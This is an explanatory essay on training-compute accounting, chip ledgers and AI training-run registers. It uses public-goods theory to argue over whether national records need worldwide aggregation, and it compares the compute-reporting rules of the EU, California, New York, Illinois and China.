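# Compute accounting and registers of AI training runs: why national records may need to be added up worldwide

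## What compute ledgers and training-run registers record

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps that computers carry out to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. During training, software passes huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and, after each portion, adjusts the model's internal settings to improve its predictions slightly. Training the largest models takes 10^25 FLOP or more, a one followed by 25 zeros. A training run is one continuous effort to train a model, at one site or several. Since 2023 governments have begun to ask developers how large their biggest runs are, and some also want to know who holds the chips. A national ledger is a state's own record of runs, chips or both.

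Total compute, measured in FLOP, is different from the speed of a chip, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Large runs need many chips because one chip would take far too long. The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, has a rated speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training, so a single H100 would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Finishing in 100 days would take about 11,600 H100s at full speed, and in practice a good many more, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. To shorten these waits, developers usually pack the chips close together and join them with very fast cables. Sastry, Heim and colleagues calculated in *Computing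 Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling.

### Why regulators count compute

Lawmakers can use training compute to single out the most powerful models earlier than they could with capability tests, which would be ideal but need a model to test. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that developers can estimate compute before training begins, that others can verify it afterwards, and that models trained with more compute tend to perform better. Because large runs cost millions of dollars, a compute threshold (an amount of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which a legal duty applies) does not affect universities and small firms. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found that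 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Those figures cover more than training, but they indicate the scale of spending.

Compute also leaves physical traces. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects made by a handful of companies, and large numbers of them sit in buildings the size of several football fields with large power connections. Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for compute as a policy tool on this difference. They also concede that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show which models run there. Other measures are even harder to check from outside. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities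 for pacing the frontier*, considers pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training and which can't be measured without the model itself.

Compute is a rough proxy for danger. A specialised biology model can pose serious risks with a tiny fraction of the compute used for a large language model, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount that a given ability requires. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now favours a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 alone therefore misses some of the strongest models in the world. This is a good argument for changing the threshold or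 adding other criteria, but a weaker one against recording compute, since McCandlish was correcting outsiders who had overestimated the company's compute.

Those outsiders have little information, because developers seldom publish their compute totals. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that independent estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30 and that half of the models in the main public dataset have no estimate. A 30-fold error is larger than the tenfold gap between a threshold of 10^25 and one of 10^26.

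### A stock of chips and a list of runs

"Compute" can mean the hardware or the work that the hardware does, and each needs its own kind of record.

A chip ledger records the stock of physical chips, listing each chip's identifying number, owner and location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which owners register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator and must update the entry with each sale. The paper rates this as feasible within a year. It adds a separate register of data centres, including buildings that hold no AI chips yet but that an owner could convert, and suggests one megawatt of power, or about 1,000 H100s, as a possible cut-off. Because chips differ in speed, adding up the entries in a ledger requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, which is the number of H100s with the same computing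 speed.

Sources differ on whether numbering chips is a solved problem. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk treated it as solved, since manufacturers already mark advanced chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. A few months later, Sastry and colleagues still called it an open question how to add an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. Both views could be right if the existing marks are good enough for tracking chips with honest owners, but a smuggler with tools could defeat them.

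A register of training runs lists events. An entry names the developer, the size of the run in FLOP and its date, and may add the site. Nobody has to update it when the chips change hands. The two records serve different questions:

| Question | Chip ledger | Run register |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds enough chips to train a model above 10^26 FLOP? | sufficient | no help |
| Have chips disappeared on the way from seller to buyer? | sufficient | no help |
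| Which developers declared a run above the threshold, and when? | no help | sufficient |
| Could the chips at a site have carried out the run declared there? | needed | needed |
| Was there room at that site for another run that nobody declared? | needed | needed |

Suppose a ledger lists 20,000 H100s at one site, and a register lists a single run there, of 5 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days. At their rated speed, the chips could have performed at most about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so the declared run accounts for about a third of the maximum. The rest may have gone to answering customers' requests or to small experiments, or the chips may have run below their rated speed or stood idle. The two records together cannot rule out a second large run, but they do rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP at that site in those 90 days. Sastry and colleagues make a similar point about compute providers, the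 companies that rent out computing. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much computing each customer used, and that amount may be too small to have trained some systems.

Without the run register, a regulator looking at 20,000 chips cannot tell one giant project from a hundred small ones, which is why the essay in Asterisk proposed both records. Most AI development also takes place on rented chips, so the owner named in the ledger is often not the developer. The register alone holds only what developers chose to declare, so a regulator cannot tell an undeclared run from one that never took place. The US government briefly required companies to report both kinds of information. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, covered large computing clusters, with their location and total power, and training runs above a compute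 threshold.

### Location, owner or user

An Irish leasing company might own a hire car that is kept in Spain and driven by a family from Norway. A statistician could assign the car to Spain by location, to Ireland by owner, or to Norway by user. Each choice follows a different counting basis, a rule that assigns the thing counted to a country. If all three countries use the same basis, the car appears once in their combined total. If Spain counts by location and Ireland by owner, the car appears twice, and this double counting makes the total too high. If Spain counts only cars that Spanish companies own, while Ireland and Norway count only cars on their own roads, the car is left out, and this gap makes the total too low.

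AI chips can be counted by the data centre where they are located, by the operator that possesses them, which is usually a compute provider, or by the developer that uses them, who may never visit the data centre. Inspectors need to know the location. A government that wants to stop a training run needs to know the operator, who can cut the customer off. Finding out which country's companies are building the largest models requires counting by user. A training run is harder to assign to a country than a chip, because a run can use sites in two countries at once. A rule based on location must then either split the run's FLOP between the countries or count it twice.

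In export control, governments have already had to deal with the difference between where a chip is and who uses it. For years, American restrictions on advanced chips mainly covered physical shipment. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule that extends the controls to remote users, reasoning that customers can use restricted chips through data centres in third countries without importing any.

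### Recording, verifying and limiting

An entry in a register records what someone has reported. Checking whether the report is true and deciding whether the activity should be allowed are separate tasks. Much of the argument over compute records comes from people who hear a proposal for one of these three things and object to another.

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a scheme that combines recording, verification and limits in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each AI company would log every use of its chips in hours and publish, perhaps every two weeks, the share that went to each purpose. A third-party auditor would then verify the disclosure. The scheme is meant to slow AI development by agreement, and in their illustration, research into stronger models falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic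 version of the audit, but they argue that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. One of their main concerns is computing that takes place outside the company's own log. A national record has the same gap if it covers only computing done within the country.

Regulators could also verify the training run itself. The Asterisk essay describes a method from the Harvard researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which chips store occasional snapshots of their calculations and a regulator compares them with what the developer declared, in a form that protects trade secrets. The essay counts parts of this method as open research problems. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes building a location check into the chip that the owner cannot switch off and without which the chip does not work. Such a check would restrict the chip's use as well as verify its location, so a state that agreed to a plain register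 would not thereby have agreed to the check.

### Where the idea came from

The Asterisk essay is one of the earlier full sketches of such a system. Its author, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, proposed a chip registry that would track each chip from owner to owner and record which chips were damaged or retired. Anyone with a large number of chips would also "preregister" training runs, probably with the same registry keeper, and describe the planned model, safety measures and tests. The author thought a government agency was the most plausible keeper, but also mentioned an international agency, an industry association and an independent watchdog.

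In July of the same year, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made a narrower proposal. Developers of models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest, would confidentially tell their government each model's size, training methods, data and known abilities. The models themselves would stay with the companies. The proposal would have placed no other substantive duties on developers, but it would have made deploying or using an unregistered model illegal.

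Hadfield then worked the idea out in detail with McKernon, Glasser and colleagues in *AI Model Registries* (2024). In their design, developers report training compute in FLOP, accurate to within 10% and including later fine-tuning, along with the number of parameters, the training data, the hardware and safety test results. They confirm or update their entries twice a year. A new version of a model needs a complete new entry only when it exceeds its predecessors by a set margin, for example 20% more compute. Developers need no licence, but those who don't register face fines in proportion to turnover. Businesses must check that the models they use are on the register.

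This register lists models rather than training runs, and developers must register a model before deploying it publicly. A developer could therefore finish a very large run, keep the model for internal use and never file an entry. The preregistration described in the Asterisk essay would have required the developer to register the run before starting it.

Both model registries are national by design. McKernon and colleagues reason that a register must be backed by fines and court orders, which national governments can impose. They want national registers to use compatible standards, suggest that one country could recognise an entry made in another, and leave a shared international register for later. Chips move across borders, and writers on chip registries considered international versions sooner. Sastry and colleagues listed an international chip registry among their options. *Domestic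 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a group of allied states track each advanced chip from factory to destruction, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a record to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material.

A company in one country may own a chip that is installed in a second and used by a developer in a third, and one training run may use several sites. Separate national ledgers, each kept by its own rules, may still be enough for each government to apply its own laws. But the overlaps and gaps between them could be so large that someone has to combine them into a global register that lists each chip and each run once. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator who gathers such data becomes an unusually attractive target for spies, and they were considering a single regulator, not a register of the whole world's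 data.

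## The theoretical argument for adding up worldwide

Whether to combine national ledgers depends partly on which level of government should do which job. The usual guide is subsidiarity, the principle that a task should move up a level only if the lower level cannot do it well. The European Union has written it into its treaties. According to the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, where the EU and its member states share a power, the EU may act only if the states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves (necessity) and the EU can do better because of the action's scale or effects (added value).

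A case for a global register has to show both that national registers fail at some task and that a global one would do better. If the national entries are faulty, a world body that adds them up will have the same errors in its totals. The subsidiarity test also leaves a lot to judgement. The EU's Court of Justice had never struck down a measure for breaching subsidiarity, according to a 2021 working paper that the European Parliament cites.

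Efficiency is only one reason to leave tasks to local or national bodies. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), drawing on the philosopher Andreas Follesdal, adds that people may value governing themselves even where a higher body would be more efficient. Local bodies also tend to know local conditions better, as *A Principled Account of AMR Global Governance Solidarity, Subsidiarity, and Stewardship* argues about resistance to antibiotics. Similarly, a national regulator probably knows its country's data centres better than a worldwide body would.

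The economist Todd Sandler states this argument more exactly in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). He argues that a decision-making body should govern the same area that its decisions affect. A body that governs too small an area ignores people outside it who benefit, and so does too little, while one that governs too large an area makes some people pay for things that don't help them. A register that a state uses to enforce its own reporting law mostly has effects at home, but one that could be used to warn other countries of a dangerous run has effects abroad, which the state paying for it has little reason to take into account.

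### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists call something a public good, as with clean air, if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be prevented from using it. Everyone is tempted to let others pay for it, and the problem is worse between countries because there is no world government to levy a tax.

How bad the problem gets depends on how the separate contributions combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that they simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside the sum. If the countries' contributions are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the amount that everyone enjoys can be:

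- the sum, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + …, as with cuts in greenhouse gas emissions;
- the smallest contribution, min(x₁, x₂, x₃, …), which is the weakest-link rule;
- the largest contribution, max(x₁, x₂, x₃, …), which is the best-shot rule.

Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link, retold in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, is an island where each resident builds a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Barrett (2007) organised much of *Why cooperate?*, a book on global public goods, around the same division. In an earlier chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett gave disease eradication as an example of a weakest-link good, since the whole effort fails if one country fails to eliminate the disease, and the discovery of a polio vaccine as an example of a best-shot good.

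A world total of chips or training compute is a sum, so if a country with 1% of the world's chips keeps no ledger, the chip total is 1% too low, which hardly matters for most uses. Jonathan Anomaly (2009) makes the same point about climate change in a review of Barrett's book, where he says that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make a difference.

Finding a hidden run is closer to a weakest-link good. A developer that wants to avoid attention can look for the country with the poorest records, and excellent records elsewhere won't help. Disease surveillance works the same way. Barrett recalls in the Task Force chapter that Chinese authorities kept secret the outbreak of SARS, a severe lung disease. International rules at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China broke no reporting duty. Within weeks the disease had spread around the world.

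Unlike an epidemic, which can start in any village, a very large training run requires thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A weak national ledger therefore matters only in the relatively few countries where a developer could get that much computing power.

Some of the supporting work follows the best-shot rule. Once one government or institute publishes a good method for counting FLOP, the others can use it.

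Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort falls short by less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, and by more under the best-shot rule. On the island, a resident who builds a low dyke floods their own house too, so they have little reason to leave the work to the neighbours. The smaller shortfall would help detection, but Sandler argues that it depends on the countries having similar incomes and preferences. A state that earns money by renting out data centres and asking few questions has different preferences from one that fears what its neighbours are training. A poor state may want a good ledger but be unable to afford one.

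### A run that no ledger shows

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and splits the work equally between data centres in three countries. Each country requires an entry only if the computing done on its own territory exceeds 10^26 FLOP. Each country's share is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer files no entry in any of them.

Adding up the three ledgers does not reveal the run, because each country applied the threshold to its own part and recorded nothing. A global register that only collected national entries would omit the run too.

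If every country applies a local threshold T, a run split equally over n countries stays within the threshold in each one as long as its total is no more than n × T. With three countries and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a run could reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP without exceeding any of them. Lawmakers could lower the local threshold to T/n, but they don't know n in advance. Guarding against a ten-way split would mean a threshold of 10^25, which would also cover many smaller runs that nobody had split. Even then, someone would have to recognise that three entries of 4 × 10^25 in three countries' registers are parts of the same run.

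A simpler option is to require the developer to report the whole run, wherever the computing takes place. The developer's home country then receives one entry of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and nobody has to add up records across borders. Similarly, the first principle in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) is to count all the compute that goes into a project, though the paper makes exceptions, such as for the compute behind open resources that already existed.

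This solves the problem in the example only if the home country has such a rule and the developer obeys it. If developers from two countries train a model together and both report the whole run, the run appears twice, so both entries should give the same run number or name the same lead developer.

### One batch of chips in three ledgers

In the second example, a company from country A owns 100,000 chips. They are in a data centre in country B, and a developer from country C rents all of them. Each country's entry depends on its counting basis:

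| | Counting by owner | Counting by location | Counting by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Country B | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Country C | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

If A counts by owner, B by location and C by user, all three enter 100,000 and the sum is 300,000. If A counts by location, B by user and C by owner, the sum is zero. In both cases, every entry is correct under its own country's rule, so an auditor checking any single ledger would find no mistake.

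A single agreed counting basis solves this problem completely. All three countries then use the same column, and every column adds up to 100,000. The choice of column changes only which country's count includes the chips.

Without an agreed basis, even a total that looks right is weak evidence, because counting some chips more than once can hide the omission of others. Suppose the world has 300,000 chips. If 100,000 of them are each recorded in three ledgers and the other 200,000 in none, the ledgers add up to 300,000 even though two thirds of the chips are missing.

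Some standards need no enforcement once countries have a reason to conform. Barrett's example in the Task Force chapter is the side of the road on which people drive. Sweden switched in 1967 to match its neighbours, and it needs no treaty to keep it from switching back. A common basis for counting chips is partly like this, since everyone who wants a usable total gains from a shared rule. But if quotas or duties came to depend on the entries, each country would prefer the basis that assigns the chips to another country. One way to avoid this dispute is to record the owner, location and user of every chip and publish three separate totals, one by owner, one by location and one by user.

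### What each purpose requires

A national ledger is enough for some uses of compute records. The uses that come up most often are spotting a large run, knowing a country's share of the world total, and finding missing chips.

The home country's register is enough to spot a run that the developer is willing to declare, provided the register covers whole runs. Other governments may want to know about the entry, but a message would be enough to inform them.

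A run that the developer wants to hide is harder to find. The main method is compute accounting, as in the earlier example of the site with 20,000 H100s. If the declared uses leave too little compute for a large run, there was no hidden large run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) limits this conclusion to the computing clusters that the check includes. A cluster in a country without a ledger falls outside it. The amount of compute left over is also uncertain. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so an operator may honestly declare a run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

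Compute accounting within one country can also miss a split run, and in this case adding up the countries' results does help. Suppose three countries each have about 130,000 H100s, which could perform at most about 10^27 FLOP per country in 90 days. Inspectors in each country trace 96% of that to declared uses. The unexplained 4% is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well below a threshold of 10^26, so each country correctly concludes that nobody on its territory carried out a large undeclared run. But the three remainders add up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for the split run in the first example. To rule that run out, someone has to add up the remainders, or the countries have to agree on a much smaller permitted remainder for each. The problem is smaller if developers can't easily split a run between countries in practice, which is a separate question.

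A country cannot calculate its share of the world total from its own ledger alone, because it also needs the total. Double counting in that total distorts the share. If a fourth country, D, has 100,000 chips and the only others in the world are the batch in the second example, D's true share is half. With that batch counted three times, D appears to have a quarter. A government that wanted to negotiate limits in proportion to holdings would therefore need a world total on one counting basis. It might not need every country's ledger, since small holders barely change the result and outside estimates of chip production could fill some of the gaps.

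Missing chips don't show up within one ledger either. Suppose a manufacturer in A exports 10,000 chips to B, but B records only 9,000 arriving. Both ledgers are correct, and only comparing them reveals that 1,000 chips have disappeared. For one shipment, two officials could do this with a spreadsheet. But if all 10,000 chips reach B and B sends some on to D, the ledgers of A and B will match even if chips disappear on the way to D, so B and D have to compare their records too.

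*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide registry of chips. Chip makers and their suppliers would report production and sales to an internationally coordinated body, and inspectors would check the entries against factory logs, customs papers and the purchases of large cloud companies. This would allow a full material balance, which compares all the chips produced with those declared, lost or retired. The records would have to be nearly complete, because chips held legally in a country that keeps no records would look the same as stolen ones.

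### From a world total to a world body

Some purposes therefore require figures from several countries, but this does not show that the world needs a new organisation to combine them. That claim needs a separate argument, and there is a serious case against it.

If a few states host most of the large developers and chip makers, their ledgers contain most of the information people want. Five states can share records through ten bilateral exchanges. They can agree on one counting basis, require their developers to report whole runs and compare their export figures without a central organization. Any state that wants a world total can add up the figures itself. Exchanging totals and answering specific queries also avoids gathering every entry in one place, which Sastry and colleagues warned would attract spies.

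According to the theory of public goods, agreements between a few countries are easier to enforce, because a threat works only if carrying it out doesn't hurt the country that made it. Barrett's example in the Task Force chapter is pollution in the Great Lakes, where Canada and the United States can each promise to clean up only as long as the other does. When an agreement has many members, stopping the common effort to punish one defector harms all the others. Two states that swap compute records are in the same position as Canada and the United States, since if one stops sending records, the other can stop too without losing anything it was still receiving.

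One country may even compile the world total alone. Under Barrett's condition, the country that gains most from a public good will probably provide it whenever its own benefit exceeds the cost of provision, whatever the others do. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to AI, the "privileged group" of states with enough resources and self-interest to provide a good without waiting for the rest. A state worried about rivals' training runs might well think a world total worth the cost of compiling it. It could also keep the total secret, which would make it what economists call a club good, one that members can share while excluding others. Sandler finds that members can provide such goods efficiently, except where the weakest-link rule applies.

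The national route also has some historical support. Blomquist and colleagues note that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food developed nationally or regionally before they became international. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should focus on domestic governance first, because international institutions are weakening and a country with working practices at home will be better prepared for a rare chance to cooperate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* cites work on the benefits of polycentric governance (governance with many centres), which leaves more room for experiment and provides more backup than a single higher authority would. If three countries count FLOP by different methods, they may learn which method is best, but their figures can't be meaningfully added together until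 they settle on one.

This case is strong for the world total, which is a sum, but weaker for hidden runs. Five states can keep perfect records and still miss a run on rented chips in a sixth. Bringing in the sixth state may take money and training, which could come from somewhere other than a central authority. *Decolonising global health*, which applies subsidiarity to pandemics, combines a duty not to abandon weaker units with respect for their own judgement about what help they need. The smallpox programme is an encouraging precedent. By the estimate Barrett uses in the Task Force chapter, it cost about $100 million and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. But the World Health Organization ran it, so the example supports helping the weakest country but doesn't show that bilateral deals would have been enough.

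Bilateral exchange also assumes that the states with the most compute are willing to send each other their records. Rivals may refuse, or may send figures the other side doesn't believe. A third party that both sides trust could then be useful even if only two countries took part. This mistrust is probably a better argument for an international institution than the number of countries, and the institution it supports would be much smaller than a world regulator. Blomquist and colleagues see a related danger in great powers acting alone, since their uncoordinated decisions can speed up a race.

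A network is an option between separate deals and a world body. Sandler recommends loose networks where members have to share little more than information, because each can keep running its own affairs. The example is a tsunami warning system for the Indian Ocean, estimated to cost $20 million to $60 million, which would link coastal states to equipment already working in the Pacific. Compute ledgers could work the same way, with national offices using one form and one counting basis and sending alerts when a shipment or a remainder doesn't match.

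The strength of the case for a few states therefore depends on where the chips and developers are. Every new country that rents out enough computing for a large run is another possible weakest link. The number of pairwise relationships to maintain also grows faster than the number of countries. Ten states have 45, and thirty have 435.

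## What existing laws make developers report, and to whom

The laws now in force produce much less information than the national ledgers of chips or FLOP in the examples so far. In the European Union, a developer has to show the authorities that a model has passed a compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois use a threshold to decide which developers their laws cover, but none requires a developer to tell the state how much compute a model took. China's published filing rules don't require a figure for training compute either. The only scheme that covered both large training runs and large groups of chips was American, and it ended in January 2025.

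### The EU's two-week notification

The *EU AI Act* has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The language models behind chatbots are an example. Under Article 51, regulators presume that such a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model then counts as having systemic risk, and its provider, the company that places it on the market under its own name, has extra duties such as safety testing and incident reporting.

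The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers plan large runs well ahead, so the two weeks can start before training does. The European Commission's *Article 52*, in the consolidated text as of July 2026, requires the notification to include the information needed to demonstrate that the model meets the condition. A credible estimate above 10^25 would presumably be enough. The article does not require the provider to name the data centre, its country or the owner of the chips.

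A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that its provider has not reported, if it learns about the model another way. It must publish an up-to-date list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The public therefore gets the names of the models, but not necessarily any compute figures.

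Article 53 of the *EU AI Act* requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and show it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for these models. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the computational resources used in training (for example, in FLOP), the training time and the energy consumption. No other law discussed here requires such a detailed record of compute. But providers don't file this record, so officials have to know which provider to ask for it.

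The European Commission explains in its published questions and answers that these rules apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. The EU therefore counts by market, which doesn't match any of the three counting bases described earlier. If ten jurisdictions each register the models sold to their residents, a model sold in all ten will appear ten times, and a model sold nowhere won't appear at all. Counting this way suits a regulator that protects people in its own market, but it makes the entries unsuitable for adding up.

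Models that are never sold are the more serious problem. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that plans to sell its model in Europe has good reason to notify early, but one that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP and uses it only to speed up its own research may never have to notify.

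The AI Act allows more sharing than the American laws do. Under Article 78, the Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The EU would therefore already have a legal basis for the kind of bilateral exchange of compute records discussed in the previous section.

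### Three American states with nearly the same law

The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those the developer uses for later fine-tuning and other major changes. A frontier developer has trained or begun to train such a model. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

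The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website when it releases a new frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages, the intended uses and a few similar facts, and large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. The law doesn't require the report to state the compute or chips used. The existence of a report doesn't prove that a model exceeded 10^26 FLOP, because developers also publish such documents for smaller models.

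Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Unlike the EU rules, these summaries can cover models that the developer never releases. But they describe a model's risks rather than its size, so an official couldn't use them to enter the model in a compute ledger.

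From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which developers the law covers. This is currently difficult because outside estimates of training compute are unreliable and the law does not provide anyone with a better figure.

New York's law comes closer to a register. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part. The state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New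 York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The portal registers companies, not training runs. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists what the statement must contain:

- the developer's name and every name it trades under;
- its main address and its offices in New York;
- its significant owners;
- three contact people.

A company files one statement covering all its models and renews it every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of a model or the information changes materially. DIGIT publishes the list of companies that have filed. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalties under the act. Over a year that is $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company that has to register.

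DIGIT could turn this into a compute register without a new law. The bill text before the New York State Assembly (2026), the companion to the version that became law, lets the office consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. A rule requiring developers to report the FLOP of each model would seem to fit. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a stronger bill that two legislators introduced at the end of October. The bill would let DIGIT limit the compute developers use for training and for automated AI research. DIGIT could hardly enforce such a limit without records of compute use, so the bill would probably lead to compute reporting. It would also cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, including well-funded developers with no products to sell yet.

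Illinois copied New York's registration requirement and made renewal annual. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that registration starts on 1 January 2027, and that the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. These could include compute logs, but the auditor reports on whether the company follows its safety framework, not on the size of its training runs. Developers must supply their risk summaries in machine-readable form, which would make the files of several governments much easier to combine.

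Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in one of the three states, which means practically every major developer in the world. California's law doesn't mention a territorial link, so courts would have to settle any dispute over how far it extends. New York's applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and Illinois uses similar words for its registration duty. A large developer that trained an unreleased model in a New York data centre would therefore have to register there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host other developers' models are not frontier developers, so the data centre's owner would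 not have to register.

Officials in California and Illinois may pass incident reports to their legislature, their governor, the federal government and state agencies, but neither state's list includes a foreign regulator. DIGIT may send incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities", a term the act doesn't define. The term may cover the European Commission, but a cautious official would want legal advice before sending it anything.

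Under the state laws, a developer can meet the duty to report incidents by complying with an equivalent federal rule, once the state has designated that rule, though New York still requires a copy of each report. A wider system could use the same method to let one government accept a compute entry filed with another, but so far the states allow it only for federal rules.

### China's filing rules

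In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that easily includes a general chatbot.

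The measures refer to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms for what the filing must contain. Article 24 of those rules lists the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text for publication. The list doesn't mention training compute or chips, but it ends with an open reference to other information, so officials can use the filing forms to request more than the rules specify.

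Article 19 of the measures requires providers to explain the source, size and type of their training data during an inspection. An official who also knew the model's parameter count could use the data's size to roughly estimate the training compute. Computing power appears in the measures only as a resource that the state wants companies to share and use efficiently.

China's measures exclude models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. European rules also leave out models that a company keeps to itself, although the two systems require quite different filings because the Chinese rules are largely about what a service tells its users.

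| | EU | California | New York | Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | more than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations; for registration, also revenue above $500 million | same as New York | public service that can influence opinion |
| Who files | provider of the model | frontier developer, with more duties for large ones | same as California | same as California | provider of the service |
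| Link to the jurisdiction | sale or supply in the EU | none stated | development, deployment or operation there, even in part | for registration, same as New York | service to the public in mainland China |
| When | within two weeks of reaching the threshold or foreseeing it | at release; every three months; incidents within 15 days | before operating, then every two years; every three months; incidents within 72 hours | before operating, then every year; every three months; incidents within 72 hours | within ten working days of launch, under the 2022 rules |
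| Authority | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency; Attorney General for incidents | Cyberspace Administration |
| Public part | list of models | reports on the developer's website | the same, plus a list of companies | the same, plus a list of companies | list of filed services |
| Sharing abroad | yes, under a confidentiality arrangement | no stated route | unclear | no stated route | no stated route |
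| Compute figure filed | enough to show that the model passed the threshold | no | no | no | not in the published rules |

These records don't contain comparable numbers. If they did, combining them wouldn't be much work, because there are so few large models. Crowell & Moring counted only a handful above 10^26 FLOP when Illinois passed its law, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

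### The American order that covered runs and chips

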